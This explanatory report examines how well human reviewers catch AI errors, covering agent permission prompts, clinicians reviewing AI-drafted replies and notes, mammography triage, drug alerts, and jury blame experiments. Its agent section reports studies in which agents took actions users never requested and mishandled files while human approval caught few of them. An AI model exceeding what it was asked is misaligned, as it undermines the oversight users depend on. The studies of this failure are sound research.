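In most of these experiments the AI was wrong often. At work it may be wrong once in 1,000 records, which makes watching for errors a different kind of job. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 100 records a day would meet about ten errors in 100 working days, or 10,000 records. If she catches 70% of errors and wrongly stops 2% of correct records, she would catch seven of the ten and raise about 200 false alarms, so only about one in thirty of her stops would be justified. If the AI were wrong one time in ten, about four in five of her stops would be justified, with no change in her skill.

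She therefore learns on the job that stopping a record is nearly always a mistake. A colleague who approved all the records without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time and could go unnoticed for months.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when targets were present in 50% of searches, 16% when they were present in 10%, and 30% when they were present in 1%. Cancers are rarer still in breast screening, at three or four per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

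*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested the effect in a working clinic by inserting extra cases into the routine work of 14 radiologists. This resembles a planted-error test, in which an organisation inserts known errors into reviewers' work to measure how many they catch. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case, and they missed more cancers than colleagues did in a laboratory session where cancers were common. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

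These studies concern tumours and shapes on a screen, so applying them to AI errors is an extrapolation. If the laboratory figures held for AI, a reviewer's detection rate would fall from 84% to 70% when the AI's error rate improved from 10% to 1%. The public would still be better off, because she would miss three errors per 1,000 records instead of 16. But a detection rate measured on the older, worse system would overstate the share of the new system's errors that she catches.

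When errors are rare, careful review also takes many hours for each error caught. If one record in 1,000 contains an error, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each record and catches 70% of the errors reads for about 48 hours for each one she finds. A manager who sees that figure will be tempted to give her less time per record. But if a hospital letter takes two minutes to read and she has 30 seconds, she can compare only about a quarter of it with the AI's summary. Unless she knows where to look, she can catch at most roughly 25% of the errors, however skilled she is.

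### Approving what an agent does

AI agents carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands, and may show the user a permission request before they act. These requests are a new point of human review, and many of these problems occur there together. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people check an agent depends on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action.

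Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and in each session it swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

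Anthropic was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a reason to publish a low figure for people. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Developers protecting their own work might do better, though probably not well enough to match the automated check.

Even a careful user may learn little from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and more time to review the request wouldn't help a user who never opens the script.

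Review works better where people can compare an action with what they wanted. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may be changes of mind, but the person who set the task can at least judge a plan.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per decision. Much of the shortfall came from a single action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed, perhaps because it seemed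 useful. They blocked about two-thirds of the other unrequested actions.

These reviewers had no technical training, but they had advantages that Anthropic's testers lacked. They knew the day's goals, and each request described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Unrequested actions were also common, and the session ended after 18.

Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people more vigilant. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance and then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18. They allowed 66.8% of the unrequested actions that came up for approval, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

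Some users may be moving from approving each action to interrupting the agent as it works. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

Evidence from clinics is also encouraging. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments and found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't. The doctors could question and examine patients themselves. The researchers didn't plant errors, though, so the trial doesn't show how many the doctors would have caught.

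### Judging a checkpoint

Noticing an error isn't enough if the reviewer fails to correct it, as happened in the London case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats the ability to intervene as a combination of understanding and control. Anthropic's testers had control because they could refuse a command with one click. The driver in the Uber crash also had control, but almost no time to use it.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for success: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants missed the first standard in the first block and the second in the other three. A checkpoint has a better chance of meeting either one under these conditions:

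- The reviewer has evidence that would reveal the error and that doesn't come from the AI, such as the original letter, the patient or her own knowledge of what she asked for.
- She has time to examine that evidence, including at the end of a long session.
- She could do the task well without the AI, and has enough experience to reject confident advice.
- Errors are frequent enough to keep her looking, or the organisation plants some.
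- She finds out which of her decisions were wrong.
- She can change or stop the output before it does harm, and doing so is part of her job.

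## Do clinicians who sign off AI output catch its errors?

A clinician who approves an AI-drafted reply to a patient has much of what a reviewer needs. She can read the patient's message, open the medical record and change the draft before anyone acts on it. Many clinicians wrote these replies themselves until recently, so they know how to do the task without the AI.

### One reply, from the patient to the send button

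Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. A language model drafted a reply suggesting that the drug might require changes to her diet. A physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

In a typical system, such a reply goes through four steps, and an error can enter at any of them.

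| Step | How an error can enter | Where someone could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient writes | She leaves out a symptom, or doesn't know that she is pregnant | In her answer to a follow-up question |
| Software collects her details | The summary of her record is incomplete or out of date | In the full record |
| The model drafts a reply | It misreads the message, gives wrong advice or fails to ask something | By comparing the draft with her message, or from medical knowledge |
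| The clinician edits and sends it | She overlooks a mistake or adds one | When the patient writes back or gets worse |

The clinician reviews the draft last, so in principle she can correct errors from every earlier step. But she can find only some of them by reading it. The advice about diet contains no obvious falsehood, and to see what is wrong with it she has to think of a question that isn't in the draft.

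### Four faulty drafts

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians caught errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The study is described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed drafts replying to 18 fictitious messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

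Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, they missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to check whether its doctors are paying attention would therefore overestimate how many errors they catch.

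The simulation had no group of physicians who wrote replies without AI, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. The participants might also have taken more care with real patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a higher share than clinicians see at work, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer.

### Drafts in real inboxes

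Clinicians at work can also ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the logs covered more than 55,000 messages, and staff started with the draft in 19.4% of cases where they saw one.

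Choosing whether to use a draft may stop more errors than editing it does. Suppose staff pick drafts regardless of whether they are faulty, and miss two-thirds of the errors in the drafts they use, as Biro's physicians did. Of 100 faulty drafts, they would use about 19 and send about 13 with errors uncorrected. They would send fewer if they rejected faulty drafts more often than good ones. But the logs record only which drafts people used, not why they rejected the others or whether the messages they sent were correct.

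Improving safety in this way takes time. Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies written from scratch, but time spent reading and discarding other drafts often cancelled out the saving. As drafts improve, clinicians will probably use more of them, so more errors could get through even if each draft is less likely to contain one. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the model.

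A much larger data set, of 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinicians' replies, comes from Dartmouth. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 144,000 of the pairs, then compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies in three test sets totalling 700 messages. They estimated how much editing the drafts would need, but did not observe clinicians editing them. According to the paper, clinicians wrote the replies in the data set, and the hospital network doesn't allow the models to be used on live messages, although the university's press release describes the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft responses.

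Their score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply and R is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers. A draft that contains everything the clinician wanted to write will therefore still score badly if most of it is surplus. The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Clinicians evidently disagree a great deal about what to write, so the amount of editing doesn't show whether a draft was correct.

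The study is more informative about what drafts leave out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. For drafts from models without special instructions or training, the figures were 2% and 5%. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies. A reviewer who only corrects what is in the draft will therefore miss the most typical fault, a confident answer where the clinician would have asked a question. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may include more questions. After additional training, small models included questions about symptoms in 29% of drafts.

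### Notes of a visit

Doctors also sign notes drafted by AI scribes. They have evidence that the AI may lack, because they were in the room. The software receives only audio, so it can't record that a patient winced or looked pale. But the doctor's memory of each visit fades during a day of appointments.

Some errors are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic reports that its Dutch-language AI scribe changed the stomach drug pantoprazole to "plantenzorg", meaning plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol to a statement that the patient was having no fun. A wrong dose of the right drug is harder to spot because it looks much more like an ordinary note.

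*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real information from the visit that the AI had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. They also found that 5.3% of the drafts had an error that could do serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly said the patient had diabetes, as in the London case, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. If the same rate applied to the whole pilot, about 400 drafts contained an error that serious.

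The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Such light editing may have been reasonable, since the physicians saw no problem worth marking down in about two-thirds of the rated drafts. Draft quality doesn't as easily explain why one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

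These figures don't give a detection rate, because the physicians who used the notes also rated them, so any errors they missed aren't in the data. In an experiment summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences of AI-generated notes and found invented information in 1.47% of them. If such errors occur independently, a note of 20 sentences has about a 26% chance of containing at least one, more than twice the rate that the Davis physicians reported. The difference could come from the software, the definitions, or errors that the Davis physicians missed. To find out, a hospital would have to plant errors in notes or have someone compare signed notes with recordings of the visits.

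### Why the clinician signs

Injured patients have clearer recourse against the clinician than against the software's developer, according to *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of clinical software. Liability is therefore a plausible reason for having clinicians review AI output, but this is an inference, since none of the studies of messages or notes reports a hospital choosing clinician review to reduce its liability. A simpler explanation is that clinicians were answering messages and signing notes long before AI, and hospitals added the software to that process. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, doesn't foresee a portal replying to patients without a clinician editing the message first, but he talks about the difficulty of the task rather than lawsuits.

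### One radiologist or two

In a Swedish breast screening trial, by contrast, researchers used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this standard, in about 106,000 women, with a system in which an AI first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image.

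The trial followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round. The detection figures per 1,000 women come from an earlier report on the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
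| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. With two readers per scan, 100 scans require 200 readings. If workload means the number of readings, the cut left about 112, so only about 12 scans in 100 got a second reader.

The increase in cancers found at screening was statistically significant. Interval cancers fell by 12%, but this change was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the result met their standard for being no worse than two readers.

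The system removes the second reader where a mistake by the AI would be most dangerous. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist will look at the scan, and the score may reassure her. Earlier experiments gave good reason to worry about this, including the one in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. The trial suggests that, at least with this AI, any such misses were too few to outweigh the extra cancers found, but it didn't measure how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

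The trial also tested the scores and the marks together, so the better results can't be attributed to the allocation of readers alone. Its findings are also limited because the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, it used a single AI system and one type of mammography machine, and none of its reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

An AI can direct human attention without removing a reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also describes, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results. Any scan the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. Unlike the Swedish system, it doesn't reduce the number of human readings, but it keeps the radiologists' judgments independent of the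 AI's.

Accounts of the Swedish trial don't mention lawsuits as a reason for keeping one radiologist or removing the other, although researchers have used mock juries to study how AI affects radiologists' liability. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* cites a shortage of breast radiologists, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) emphasizes workload and earlier detection. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the system, according to Lund University. A health service can evidently change where it uses human reviewers because of evidence about detection and staffing, without a change in who is liable for errors.

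### Drug warnings that doctors ignore

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks it against the patient's other medicines and warns her of possible interactions. She then has to decide whether to change the order or override the warning. If most warnings are trivial, she may stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

There is direct testimony that liability shaped clinical alert systems. Kesselheim and colleagues (2011), in *Clinical decision support systems could be modified*, wrote that designers and vendors sharply limited changes to their alerts because they feared being sued if they let a hospital remove a warning that could have prevented a harmful prescription. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, add that vendors' lawyers warned them about legal claims over drug interactions missing from the alerts, and that vendors' contracts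 stopped hospitals from changing the severity levels of warnings.

A vendor may be sued for leaving out a warning, while the doctor has to read the unnecessary ones. The vendor is in a similar position to the reviewer who stops every decision because only misses are penalized. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) argued in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* that unnecessary warnings may even increase the doctor's own legal risk. The software records each warning she ignores, and a patient's lawyer could use that record against her.

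The fear of litigation seems to have exceeded the risk. Ridgely and Greenberg found "practically no case law on the subject", and Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that vendors could trim their warnings without a high risk of litigation. They still recommended stronger regulation and international guidelines on which warnings matter most. Kesselheim suggested in HealthExec's *Q&A* that vendors would worry less if the government validated their methods.

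Doctors still override most medication alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* counted 850,672 alerts at one hospital in 2023, and staff overrode 98% of them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for interactions classed as very severe at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them.

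An override is often the right decision, though. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care staff override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that 84% of those overrides appear appropriate. At those rates, staff would act on ten of every 100 alerts and wrongly dismiss about 14. Even if all ten were justified, they would have acted on only about 41% of the alerts that warranted action.

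Pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, although they had dismissed nearly nine in ten of the software's most serious warnings. The pharmacists contacted them only about the few cases that seemed to need it.

Stronger warnings can also be effective. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory-level alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, compared with 54.2% for ordinary warnings and 1% for reminders. But the alerts at each level covered different problems, and doctors who complied with an alert did not necessarily agree with it.

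The best evidence for cutting warnings comes from a randomized trial in nine intensive care units, published in *The Lancet* in 2024. When the software showed alerts only for high-risk drug interactions, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. Removing the less important warnings seems to have helped doctors act on the others.

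Of the cases here, drug alerts have the clearest documented link to liability, but that link concerns what the reviewer sees rather than where she is placed, since the doctor was already making the prescribing decision. The testimony is about 15 years old and comes from researchers describing vendors' motives, and today's override rates can't show that fear of liability still drives the design. The teaching hospital traced its false alarms to technical causes, such as software that ignored individual patients' test results. Almost half of its very severe alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner.

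## Do juries blame doctors who overrule an AI?

Doctors who override a drug alert leave a record that a patient's lawyer can use against them. AI tools that read scans or recommend treatments create the same kind of record. If reviewers expect courts to punish them for overruling an AI that turns out to be right, they have a reason to defer to it. Liability could then reduce the share of AI errors they catch at any checkpoint, even if it doesn't change where reviewers are placed.

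Some physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal risk if their assessment of a patient differed from the AI's recommendation.

Juries also hear only about overrides that went wrong. When a radiologist correctly dismisses an AI's false alarm, the patient has no reason to sue.

### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

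Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested how jurors judge a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They had 1,334 mock jurors read about a radiologist being sued by a patient or the patient's family. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 of them read that the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the other 682 read that the radiologist had missed a lung cancer.

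The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five conditions. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In the other four, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or correctly flagged it, and jurors either did or didn't learn its error rate. For the AI that missed the abnormality, this was a *false omission rate* of 1%, meaning one in 100 scans it cleared was abnormal. For the AI that flagged it, this was a *false discovery rate* of 50%, meaning half the scans it flagged were normal. The table shows the share of jurors who sided with the patient by answering that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care.

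| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, about 17 fewer jurors in 100 sided with the radiologist when she overruled a correct AI than when she had no AI. Having an AI that made the same mistake did not increase jurors' support for her by a statistically significant amount.

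This should make a radiologist more cautious about dismissing a flag, but perhaps not by much. Suppose that without AI she orders a follow-up scan whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is above 5%, because above that the legal risk of a miss outweighs the cost of an unnecessary scan. If a flag raises her chance of losing a lawsuit over a miss from 56.3% to 72.9%, her expected penalty for a miss rises by about 30%, and her threshold should fall to 3.9%. It would fall further if a recorded flag also made patients more likely to sue.

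Fear of blame mainly pushes radiologists to accept the AI's false alarms. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He adds that patients then face anxiety and further tests. The same fear gives a radiologist no reason to accept the AI's misses, because ordering a follow-up on a scan that the AI cleared protects her if there is a bleed.

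Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false lowered the brain bleed figure to 48.8%, which wasn't significantly different from the figure without AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein attributes this to people's tendency to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". But a 50% false discovery rate is a weak excuse for ignoring a flag. If 5% of such scans show a bleed, a flag that is right half the time raises the chance of one from 5% to 50%. Some jurors may have corrected an inflated view of the AI, while others may have wrongly concluded that its flags were no better than guesses.

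Disclosure also made jurors more forgiving when the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed. Perhaps they reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if such an accurate AI missed it. This leniency is fair to the radiologist, but it reduces her legal incentive to search scans the AI has cleared. If courts routinely disclosed error rates, radiologists might reject more of the AI's false alarms but also look less hard for bleeds it missed.

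In the lung cancer case, disclosure changed the results by only six or seven points. With about 136 jurors in each condition, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Reading the scan before and after the AI

In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published a follow-up in *Nature Health* on whether jurors care how the radiologist worked. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

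In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the result. Among jurors given the single-reading version, 74.7% (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) of those given the double-reading version. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) gives the same figures, but its opening mistakenly describes jurors as harsher towards the radiologist who read the scan twice.

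The figure for double reading is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, so reading first may remove the whole penalty for overruling the AI. Jurors may value an opinion that the AI couldn't have influenced, or they may give credit for looking twice. Separating these explanations would require a third version in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag.

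The study can't show whether double reading finds more bleeds, because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein described a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability, and said the effect on accuracy needs more research. Judging first didn't improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment.

A hospital could therefore adopt double reading for its legal value alone, as the firm in the earlier worked example did with sign-off. With double reading, jurors were 29% less willing to blame the radiologist for the same mistake. If payouts fell by the same proportion, another check at the same price would have to catch more than 29% of the wrongly dismissed bleeds to save the hospital as much.

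### Blame for following bad advice

Whether doctors have an incentive to defer to an AI depends on how jurors treat those who overrule good advice and those who follow bad advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) compared the two in an experiment with a national sample of American adults. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer, whose hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times higher. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 the extent to which a reasonable physician could have made the same choice.

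Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans recruited in 2023.

| What the doctor gave | What the AI recommended | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 |
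| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, doctors who accepted the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than doctors who overruled it, given the same dose and the same harm. Giving the standard dose rather than the nonstandard one raised the score by only 0.68 points. Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI's advice was wrong for the patient whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants therefore judged doctors who followed bad advice less harshly than doctors who rejected good advice.

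In 2023, the AI's backing made a difference of only 0.42 points. The effect may be smaller because Americans had become less impressed by AI, or because the two teams recruited and screened participants differently. Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so they can't show whether following bad advice is safer for a doctor than having no advice.

German courts decide malpractice cases without lay jurors and rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. These physicians rated a doctor who rejected the AI's recommendation of the standard dose at 5.31, and one who accepted it at 6.03. But when the doctor gave the standard dose, whether the AI had recommended it made no statistically significant difference to their ratings. Experts may therefore judge a doctor harshly for overruling an AI to try something unusual, but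 not for overruling it to stay with standard care.

### Blame after a machine hands over

Deferring to an AI doesn't remove the blame either. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery had 130 people read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The defendant, a Black man, couldn't pay and spent significant time in jail before the charges were dropped. Auditors later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and the other half read that it came from a human expert.

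Participants assigned fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser). The average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when the adviser was human. The latter wasn't significantly different from an even split. Avery suggests that people are reluctant to fault something they don't consider capable of moral judgment. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity at 17.6 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for the human expert and 63.4 for the judge.

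The tilt toward the human was much stronger in an experiment on driving, where 30 people read about 16 accidents that happened after a car's AI had told the driver to take over. Their average rating was 12.5 on a similar scale, where 0 meant the driver and 100 meant the AI. The average for each accident was below 28, even when the accident happened soon after the handover. Avery then replaced the AI on the scale with the company that made it, and the average among new participants was still only 15.4.

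The samples are small, and the scale compares how much blame people give one human and one machine, not whether a court would hold either liable. Avery also didn't test a judge who overruled the AI, so the results don't show whether following or overruling it is safer.

As with error rates, information changed people's judgments. Avery told some participants in a further group of 80 about research showing that people perform badly when a machine hands them a task. They averaged 49.4 in the bail case, compared with 38.3 for those who weren't told. But the explanation was one-sided, and in a real trial the opposing lawyer would contest it.

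In a 2025 essay in *JAMA Health Forum*, Christopher Myers and colleagues cite other research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable for AI-related harm than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Myers calls the resulting burden "almost superhuman" because doctors must work out when to trust a system whose reasoning they can't see. Myers and his colleagues recommend that hospitals track where their AI has been right and wrong and share the results with doctors. This would help with catching errors as well as with blame, because doctors who know where the AI tends to fail have a better idea of when to overrule it.

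### Do radiologists act on the fear?

This matters for detection only if it changes reviewers' decisions. The most direct evidence is a small pilot, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then with results that the researchers had made up, which were wrong for 12 of the X-rays. In one session, the researchers told them that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would not.

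On the eight X-rays where the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary CT scan 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they thought the AI's result would be deleted and 86.0% when they thought it would be kept. On the four cancers that the AI missed, they failed to recommend a scan 2.7%, 26.7% and 33.0% of the time under the same three conditions. The difference between keeping and deleting the result was statistically significant only for the false alarms. Bernstein and colleagues assume that when an AI's result is on record, agreeing with it is the legally safe option.

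If they are right, fear of liability explains only a small part of the deference. False alarms rose by about 35 percentage points when the AI's results were on record and by 29 points when they weren't. The 5.5-point difference is about two of the 40 readings. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and couldn't be sued, so the effect may be larger at work. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings, and that over half of respondents in a survey of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

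### From a survey to a courtroom

A mock juror reads a short description alone and answers a question. At a real trial, the radiologist could explain why she disagreed with the AI, experts for both sides would testify, and the jurors would have to persuade one another. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a flag hurts the defence than of how often radiologists would lose. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but Tobia and colleagues argue that the likely jury verdict affects the settlement terms.

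Bernstein's jurors also judged only missed findings, not cases where a radiologist accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy. If jurors punished that mistake as harshly, the legal reason to defer to the AI's flags would be much weaker. Tobia's experiment comes closest to testing this, but it concerns the dose for a patient who was definitely ill.

Courts do not seem to have issued a reported judgment yet on whether a doctor was negligent for overruling a correct AI. Tacconelli and colleagues give the shortage of real cases as a reason for using simulations. They expect malpractice norms to reach doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that the American Medical Association wants legislation to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended.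 Such a law would more obviously help a doctor who followed bad advice than one who rejected good advice, so it could give doctors another reason to defer to the AI.

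## What happens when the law requires a human decision?

Some laws dictate where an organisation must use human review. In many American states, a health insurer can't refuse to pay for treatment on medical grounds unless a doctor has reviewed the claim. But this requirement doesn't settle what the doctor looks at or for how long. At one insurer, doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

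### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

The insurer was Cigna, and its system was called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, described it in March 2023, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses each was covered for. Software compared every claim with the list. If the diagnosis matched, Cigna could pay automatically. If it didn't, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to one of the company's doctors, known as medical directors, who signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

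Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way. At 1.2 seconds each, that took about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that pace. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

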